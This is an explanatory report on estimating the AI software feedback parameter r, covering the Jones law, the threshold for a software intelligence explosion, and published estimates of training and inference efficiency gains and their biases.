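# Estimating the AI Software Feedback Parameter from Language-Model Efficiency Trends and Lab Research Inputs

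## What the feedback parameter measures and why one is the threshold

The AI software feedback parameter, written r, is the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the cumulative research effort behind it. Economists call the same quantity the returns to research effort, and they have estimated it for crop yields, computer hardware and whole economies. It matters for AI because AI systems might become able to do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Better software would then let those chips do more research, which would improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. In the simplest model, progress would speed up if r were above one and slow down if r were below one.

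The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, writing that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that an explosion would necessarily follow, because improvements may become harder to find or the loop may run into a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Eth and Davidson, holds hardware constant and considers only software, because a loop that needs no new chip factories could run much faster than one that does. Eth and Davidson call the accelerating outcome a software intelligence explosion and the slowing one a fizzle.

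### Efficiency and effort

Software, in this literature, covers nearly everything about an AI system except the chips, including the network's structure, the training algorithm, the training data, the prompts, and the scaffolding (the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work through a task in steps). Researchers define software efficiency as the factor by which the computing power, or compute, needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen since a chosen starting date. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, give an example in which software in 2024 has the value 1. If models in 2025 match the performance of 2024 models with a third of the training compute, software in 2025 has the value 3.

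Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that an innovation may save more compute in large systems than in small ones, and that progress may be faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad one. A single efficiency figure hides such differences. Researchers also cannot observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from a model of how performance depends on compute, and a different model can give a different estimate of past progress.

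Software efficiency also has two forms. Training efficiency concerns how much compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level, and running efficiency (also called inference or runtime efficiency) concerns how much compute is needed to run a model of that level. Many innovations improve both, though not always by the same amount.

The input is research effort, which combines researchers' cognitive labour with the compute they use for experiments. Effort is a flow, meaning the work done in a given month or year. Cumulative effort is the total since the field began, and the definition of r uses this total.

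### The Jones law of motion

The standard way to connect effort to efficiency comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain the growth of productivity in national economies. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the law is:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here A is software efficiency and E is research effort at the same moment. The growth rate of A is its proportional change per unit of time. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace.

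The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, an effect economists call "fishing out". If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a fixed team can sustain; if β is 0.5, each doubling cuts that rate by about 29%. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is lower, they make less than twice as much because they duplicate some of one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

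The feedback parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. It is high when parallel work is productive and ideas stay easy to find.

Estimating λ and β separately takes more data than most fields have. Erdil and colleagues calculate that determining the law requires at least four dated measurements of A, even before allowing for noise. According to Ho and Whitfill, researchers have only an average growth rate for language models. However, under one condition, they can estimate the ratio of the exponents without knowing either one.

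The condition is steady growth. Suppose that efficiency has been growing at a constant rate, g_A, and effort at a constant rate, g_E. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. On the right side, the term in A shrinks at the rate β · g_A while the term in E rises at the rate λ · g_E. These cancel only if β · g_A = λ · g_E, and rearranging gives:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

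So r equals the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input. Both growth rates have to be logarithmic, which amounts to counting doublings. For example, if efficiency grows eightfold a year and effort fourfold, efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, so r is 1.5. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so this ratio agrees with the definition in terms of cumulative effort. For comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, which means that a doubling of research effort went with about a third of a doubling in productivity.

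This identity lets us estimate r before AI has automated research. Today the effort comes largely from people, and we can calculate the two growth rates from their past effort and results. Applying the result to AI researchers requires assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues state, that all kinds of research input, human or artificial, combine into a single quantity of effort that acts on software in the same way. If AI researchers differ from people in how much they duplicate one another's work, for instance, their λ will differ and so will their r.

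The identity is exact only in steady growth. Erdil and colleagues show that dividing growth rates still works well outside that case if effort rises continuously and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small. They call this the "naive method" and consider it suitable for rough calculations.

### From the law to the threshold

To see what happens after automation, replace the human researchers with AI ones. The amount of research labour is now the stock of compute, c, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI researchers run on it, so E = c · A. Putting this into the Jones law gives:

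growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

Since c is constant, only the last term can change. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour force, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and also uses up easier ideas, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the first effect wins and growth gets faster as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at an unchanging rate. And λ is larger than β exactly when r is larger than one. (The substitution treats labour as the only input; experiments need compute as well, and holding that fixed lowers the figure to compare with one.)

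Forethought illustrates the same contest with a toy model that needs no exponents. The model starts with one AI researcher on a fixed stock of hardware. Each researcher writes one paper a month, and every paper adds the same amount of progress. The researchers' productivity stays constant, but they need less compute as efficiency improves, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the number that fit on the hardware. The outcome depends on how fast the number of papers needed for each doubling rises.

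| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (slowdown) | Months taken (slowdown) | Papers needed (acceleration) | Months taken (acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |

In the slowdown, each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, but the labour force only doubles, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. In the acceleration, the number of papers needed rises by half each time while the labour force doubles, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Both cases have diminishing returns, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles at each step. If it exactly doubled, from 2 papers to 4 to 8, every doubling of efficiency would take two months.

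By the definition of r, one doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Because twice as many researchers share that work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 if the work required triples with each doubling, and about 1.7 if it rises by half.

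Forethought works through two other values of r, assuming for illustration that the first doubling takes one month. With r = 0.7, the multiplier is 1.35, and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, the multiplier is 0.63, and they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

This rule sets λ to 1, which ignores the stepping-on-toes effect. For other values, the Jones law gives a multiplier of 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). With λ at 0.5, the multiplier for r = 0.7 falls from 1.35 to 1.16, and the one for r = 3 rises from 0.63 to 0.79. Both move closer to one without crossing it. At a given r, less productive parallel work (a lower λ) therefore makes acceleration and slowdown more gradual but keeps the threshold at r = 1.

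### What happens on either side of one

Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below one. In the example with r = 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought estimates that this is very roughly equal to the yearly gain that the most powerful AI systems were making in 2025 from software, better chips and higher spending combined. If automation cut the first doubling time to three days and r were 0.9, software would double about 30 times in the first year, which Forethought counts as five years of progress at the 2025 pace. The second year would bring only about a year and a half's worth. For the first year or so, the speed of progress at the moment of automation may matter more than how r compares with one.

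When r is above one, the equations, taken literally, imply that software becomes infinitely efficient in a finite time. In the accelerating toy model, the doubling times are 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. This endless series sums to 8 months, so software would become infinitely efficient eight months after automation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of what a fixed stock of hardware can do, and to reach zero at those limits, though nobody knows how far away they are.

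Ord adds a mathematical reason for caution. The Jones law treats feedback as continuous, whereas a real loop takes time to go round: AI systems have to find an improvement, apply it, perhaps train a successor, and put the successor to work. Ord calls this interval the generation time. If there is any floor beneath it, only finitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency cannot become infinite by any date. Growth can still be faster than exponential. An equation in which progress is proportional to the square of A reaches infinity in continuous time, but in steps of fixed length it gives doubly exponential growth, which is extremely fast and never infinite. Acceleration is thus a safer reading of "r above one" than explosion. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. It too passes one exactly when λ exceeds β, but the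 numbers are not interchangeable: with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and the feedback parameter is 2.)

Ho and Whitfill have reservations about the law itself. Jones wrote it for economies whose inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automated AI research could multiply its labour force by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law also sets no limit on parallel work, so it implies that a large enough team would make unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers must wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come in sequence. These objections mainly concern the speed of an acceleration, but they also weaken any claim that a ratio measured today will hold under very different conditions.

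One is the threshold, besides, only when AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that also covers partial automation. Three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed one:

- the return to research, which under steady growth is the same ratio of growth rates as r
- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capabilities
- the percentage rise in capabilities from a 1% rise in software efficiency

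With full automation and E = c · A, the second and third factors multiply to one, so the condition becomes r > 1. While people still do much of the work, a gain in capabilities may add little to total effort, in which case even a high r is not enough. In a rough calculation for 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

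### Training efficiency and running efficiency in the loop

The step E = c · A assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research labour. This is true of running efficiency, because if each AI researcher needs half as much compute, twice as many can run on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill state in a note that the threshold is exact when A is running efficiency, and that it applies to training efficiency only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute.

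A gain in training efficiency does not by itself let a lab run more AI researchers on its chips. If the lab can train last year's model with half the compute, each copy still takes as much compute to run as before. But the lab can also use the same amount of training compute as before to train a model that would previously have needed twice as much, so its effective training compute has doubled. The new model is more capable, but it is also larger. Under the scaling rule that Forethought takes from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute, so each copy takes about 1.4 times as much compute to run and the lab can run about 29% fewer copies on the same chips. For total research labour to double, each new copy would have to do the work of about 2.8 old ones.

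Forethought notes that new capabilities have recently done more to make AI useful than cheaper versions of old ones. It counts a gain in capability as a doubling of software if the gain adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would. This definition is consistent but hard to use for measurement. Ho and Whitfill ask whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers, and say there is very little data on it. They think numbers are a poor substitute for capability at the low end, since unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably change little.

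Training efficiency and running efficiency can also grow at different speeds. Suppose a new method gets the same performance out of a model half the size. Running the model then takes half as much compute, and training it takes a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs only half as much data. If all progress were like this, training efficiency would double twice for every doubling of running efficiency, and an r calculated from training data would be twice the value that belongs in the loop. An estimate of 1.5 would then correspond to a true value of 0.75, which is below the threshold of one. Other methods improve running efficiency more. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, reduce the compute needed to run a model but not the compute needed to train the original.

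Forethought expects these effects to balance roughly. It cites OpenAI's measurements of image recognition, where running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. On that basis, it accepts an r above one for training efficiency as a rough sign that acceleration is likely. Epoch AI is more reserved, noting that training efficiency does not exactly match the quantity in the model. The similar rates in image recognition may not carry over to language models, but most of the efficiency studies Forethought could collect measured training.

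## Measuring how fast training becomes more efficient

Most estimates of r take their numerator, the growth rate of software, from studies of training efficiency. These studies measure compute as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Outside researchers work from models that already exist. Some fit an equation that relates a model's performance to its compute and release date. Others choose a fixed level of performance and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it changes over time.

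### Fitting an equation to compute and date

Many estimates of r rely on a figure from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. They began with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which relates loss to the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the amount of training text D:

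L = E + u/N^p + v/D^q

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow, and the constants u, v, p and q determine how fast.

To bring in software progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow over time even if the real ones stay the same:

N_eff = N · exp(g_N · t)  and  D_eff = D · exp(g_D · t)

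Here t is the number of years since a starting date. Under the equation, a later model performs like an older model with more parameters and more data. Fitting the equation to real models gives the two growth rates, g_N and g_D. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, training efficiency grows at the sum of these two rates. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12 months, training efficiency would double every 8 months.

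The team collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 evaluations of its own. It had all the inputs to the equation for 231 models, including loss on one of three standard collections of text. It then compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Later authors usually round the result to a doubling every 8 months, or a factor of 3 a year.

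The formula for r assumes steady growth, but an average over eleven years could hide a change of pace. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues split the period at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the rate of progress before and after each split. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they did not consider this strong evidence of acceleration.

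A more serious difficulty is that compute and software improved together. The trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while the compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold. When two causes rise together, a regression can easily attribute the effects of one to the other. In addition, no pair of models in the dataset showed even a 10,000-fold saving in compute. In 2026, an essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, whose author had worked on the study, kept the central estimate of 3 times a year but gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times, based on updated data. The top of that interval corresponds to efficiency doubling every two months.

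*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate compute from software more directly, using newer models and a broader measure of performance. A typical benchmark is useful for only a year or two before models come close to full marks, so no single test covers a long period. The paper combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. It gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model scores 50% when the two are equal and that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit could place all of them on the same scale, even those with no test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

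They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and b represents the quality of the software. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in size, so that software quality is constant. Three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168.
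2. Use this k to calculate b for every other model, and measure how fast b rises among models at the frontier of capability. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert the rise into a saving of compute. Capability stays the same if ln F falls by 0.297/0.168, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Overall frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year, so by this estimate software accounted for a little over half of the improvement.

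The result depends heavily on k, because k divides the rise in b inside an exponential. If b rises by 0.297 a year, a k of 0.20, the value for LLaMA 2, implies a gain of 4.4 times a year, while a k of 0.12, the value for LLaMA 3.1, implies about 12. The team got a range of 1 to 50 times by using each family's k in turn and including the statistical error in the trend. The estimates of k come from twelve models from one company, which is a weak basis for applying them to every other developer.

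The team also estimated k from all models with known compute, regardless of recipe. This uses far more data, but later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so k includes some of the software gain. That makes the estimates of software progress too low, at 2.7 times a year at the capability frontier and 3.5 times a year for models with the best software for their date. Regressing capability on compute and date together gave 20 times a year, but this method also has trouble separating the effects of compute and software. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also used a statistical model in a 2025 paper on how AI might progress if compute growth slowed. According to the Epoch AI essay, they found 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

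### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed level

The other method compares models of similar capability, so it needs no equation for how capability depends on compute. The researcher chooses a narrow band of capability, finds the first model in it, and then looks for later models in the band that used less compute than any before them. If the researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, the points should fall roughly along a line whose slope gives the yearly reduction in compute.

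Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this as a check on their main result. Across ten overlapping capability bands, the training compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They also held training compute roughly constant and measured how much capability rose. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, which at their average k of 0.168 is equivalent to using about 11 times as much compute.

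Aaron Scher used the same method in 2025 on models released from 2023 to 2025, measuring capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median efficiency gain across capability levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with more data was nearly 60-fold. Taking other studies into account as well, Scher estimated an overall gain of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

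Each band has only a few record-setting models, so one unusual model can change the slope enormously. One capability level in Scher's data implied a gain of 30,000 times a year. In a similar example from Ho, Denain and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year. The gap more likely arose because xAI had used a lot of compute on a less efficient model. Such cases affect medians less than averages, which is a reason to prefer Scher's median of 16 to the average of 60.

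Scher distinguished how quickly other developers catch up with an existing capability from how quickly better software advances the frontier. This method can mix the two together. Catching up can be easier because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of the model they are chasing. A software feedback loop depends on progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from, so rapid catch-up is weaker evidence for a high r than it first appears.

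The Epoch AI essay also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Converting the difference in scores into compute gives an efficiency gain of about 2 to 5 times a year.

### How far apart the estimates are

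The growth rate that enters r is logarithmic, so the table gives both the yearly factor and its natural logarithm.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Log growth rate | Range of yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pretraining only | Statistical model | 3 times | 1.10 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, updated) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3 times | 1.10 | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
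| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main result | Slope from model families | 6 times | 1.79 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, all models | Pooled slope | 2.7 times | 0.99 | 1.1 to 6.5 (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | Compute and date together | 20 times | 3.00 | 7 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct observation | Fixed capability | 10 times | 2.30 | 2 to 400 (across bands) |
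| Scher, median | Fixed capability | 16 times | 2.77 | 2 to 200 (80% interval around the judgement of 20) |

The Epoch AI essay's own best guess is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This guess covers all training, including post-training, and is a judgement based on all the evidence. The author warns that it might change from one day to the next. Moving from 3 times a year to 10 roughly doubles the log growth rate. Across the interval, that rate ranges more than fivefold, from 0.69 to 3.91.

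The rows are not fully independent, because three of the teams share authors or use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and most of their data come from similar models. Their agreement supports a severalfold efficiency gain each year, but they could all share the same error.

### What could bias the estimates

Some labs have much better algorithms and data than others, but in the 2024 study, software quality is assumed to depend only on the date. If the labs with the most compute also have the best software, some of the benefit of their software is counted as a benefit of compute, and the estimated rate of software progress is too low. The estimate is too high if developers with little compute enter the dataset only when their software is unusually good. Parker Whitfill raised this objection in a 2025 note, and according to the Epoch AI essay, the true growth rate could be as little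 as a ninth of the 2024 estimate.

Leading labs rarely say how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it or leave the models out of their analysis. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the 10^26 figure includes post-training. A commenter in the same discussion notes that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most."

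If outsiders overestimate a model's compute, they underestimate its efficiency. This affects the trend only if the error changes over time; overestimating every model's compute by a factor of two would leave the growth rate the same. If their figures were correct for 2024 models but three times too high for 2026 models, the estimated yearly gain would be too low by a factor of √3, and an estimate of 6 times a year should be about 10. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders overestimated the compute of its recent models. To correct the trend, researchers would also need to know the size of the error for earlier models.

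Distillation and synthetic data (text written by other models) push estimates up, because published figures usually leave out the compute used for the larger model they rely on. DistilBERT, an early distilled model described in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. This looks like a more than thirtyfold gain from software progress if BERT's own training compute is left out. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis. Including them lowered the central estimate only slightly, from about 6 to about 5 times a year, but labs often do not reveal which models they have distilled, so the comparison cannot fully separate distilled models from the rest.

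Developers may also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. To test this, Ho, Denain and colleagues sorted recent benchmarks by whether a leading lab had ever published a score on them, reasoning that labs would concentrate on the tests they advertise. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the advertised tests, a little over a fifth of a year's frontier progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test would miss a broader distortion, in which labs improve their models more on all exam-like tasks than on ordinary work. The Epoch AI essay treats this possibility as a reason to doubt the fast estimates only slightly more, because models do carry some of their skills over to new tasks.

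There is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how fast post-training becomes more efficient. The 2024 study excludes post-training by design, and the others capture only part of it. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10 times on difficult science and mathematics tests. Neither figure is a yearly rate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains an informal estimate of 3 times a year, but no reasoning for it. Multiplying that by 3 times a year for pretraining would give 9 times a year, which is close to the essay's best guess of 10 but adds little support for it because the post-training estimate is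 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart. If software had become 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient between the two releases. Yet the Epoch AI essay notes that the two models' algorithms do not look very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where such large gains could come from. They trained small models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes, such as better ways of encoding word order or of scaling the signals inside the network, cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so a model with all of the tested changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old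 baseline, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

That baseline was an LSTM, a type of network that was standard for text before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Current language models are Transformers. The team trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. After subtracting the unavoidable part of the loss, they fitted a power law to each type:

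loss above the minimum = constant × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's compute advantage depends on the loss at which the two are compared. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match the loss a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 operations, and 29 times as much to match the lower loss a Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10^16. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in the Epoch AI essay, gave these gains as 6.3 and 26 times. With the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

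Improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 did not have this effect. A version without four of the main ones had an exponent of 0.089, so its curve was almost as steep as with them. Gundlach and colleagues found only one other innovation whose benefit depended on scale, a change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that the model and the dataset should grow together. At very large scales, following the older rule wastes more and more compute.

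Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the paper's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the rebalancing of model and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two factors, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. The gain averages about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8 in the 2024 study. It is much lower at small scales. With 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have raised efficiency only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would bring from hardware.

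The large totals depend on a long extrapolation. The earlier version of the paper extended its curves to 10^23 operations and found a gain of over 20,000 times, although its LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17, as the Epoch AI essay points out. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the revised total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The two innovations still accounted for most of the progress in every variant, so their share of the total is more certain than the total itself.

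Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the yearly rate also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers, all with the same design, trained with more compute each year. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year, because their advantage widens with scale. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, their efficiency does not grow, because they are twice as efficient at every scale. An efficiency trend can therefore include growth that came from larger training runs rather than new inventions, and that growth would stop if compute stopped growing.

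This may not explain much of the recent trend. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and Kaplan's figures suggest the same. If developers advanced the frontier with runs below 10^26 operations, larger runs cannot be the main cause of the trend. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found the reverse for 2012 to 2023, attributing 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling. Both may be right, since they cover different periods and measures of performance.

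### Better algorithms or better data

"Algorithmic progress" usually means whatever improvement remains after accounting for compute, so it includes better training data. A model may need less text because its algorithm learns more from each page or because the pages are better, and the equation in the 2024 study does not distinguish between the two. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that data account for most of the gain. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages but now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to perform.

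Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea with a controlled experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which gathered pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful text. They trained models using recipes from some years and data from others, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Loss would not have worked as a measure because it depends on the text, which they were varying.

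At the largest scale, six years of better data had the same effect as 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. Combining the newest data and recipe gave a gain of about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. This is about a third of the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined innovations.

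The combined rate is also far below the usual estimate of 3 times a year. Patel and Han offer several reasons. Their models were too small to benefit from innovations that help mainly at scale, and they left out gains from better tokenizers (which split text into units), synthetic data and newly collected sources. Other benchmarks, such as coding tests, might have produced different numbers. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on recipes, because much of it made large training runs possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones.

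The advantage of better data may shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from careful selection. A large one can make use of mediocre text, and may do worse if strict filtering makes it train on the same pages dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on others' experiments at 10^20 to 10^22 operations, report that most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though one newer dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain. Data accounts for a large part of the measured progress in these results, but they do not establish its share in frontier models.

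Since software includes data, the source of the gain affects only the denominator of r. According to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, and the data supplier Surge AI has had more than $1 billion in revenue. If people outside the labs produce much of the improvement, counting only the labs' own researchers leaves out part of the effort behind it.

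## Measuring how fast running a model becomes cheaper, and combining the two trends

Training studies don't measure how much compute an AI researcher uses while it works, which is the quantity that enters the feedback loop most directly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research around this quantity, with efficiency gains playing the role that population growth plays in an ordinary economy. Developers rarely publish how much compute their models need to answer a question, but they do publish prices, so most estimates of running efficiency start from the price of a fixed level of performance.

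### The falling price of a fixed score

Price studies track the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, whereas some training studies track the least compute needed to reach it. In 2025, Forethought relied on an informal price analysis by Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller found that the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys from a model of given performance had doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites the same analysis for a tenfold fall in price each year, which is the same rate, since 2^(12/3.6) is about 10.

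Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that token prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year.

The pace varies widely around that average. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on games and 16 to 19 on mathematics. Costs fell by a factor of 75 a year when a level of performance was new, but by 4.7 a year two years later. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna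 matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold fall is equivalent to about 80-fold a year, which is typical of new capabilities rather than of the whole trend.

### What else is in a price

Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to AI software. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and sellers accept lower profit margins when rivals appear. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down, which would help explain why the early falls are so steep. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented on their article that AI companies also sell at a loss, using investors' money to cover the difference. This would not change the trend if the rate of subsidy were constant, but if the rate grew, the falling prices would look like rising efficiency.

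Model size is a less obvious problem. A developer can train a small model on far more text than is optimal for its training budget, which is called overtraining, or distil a large model into a small one. In either case, the small model takes less compute to run because the developer used more compute on training. Tadepalli cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting running compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Part of the saving therefore comes from bigger training budgets, which a lab with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing.

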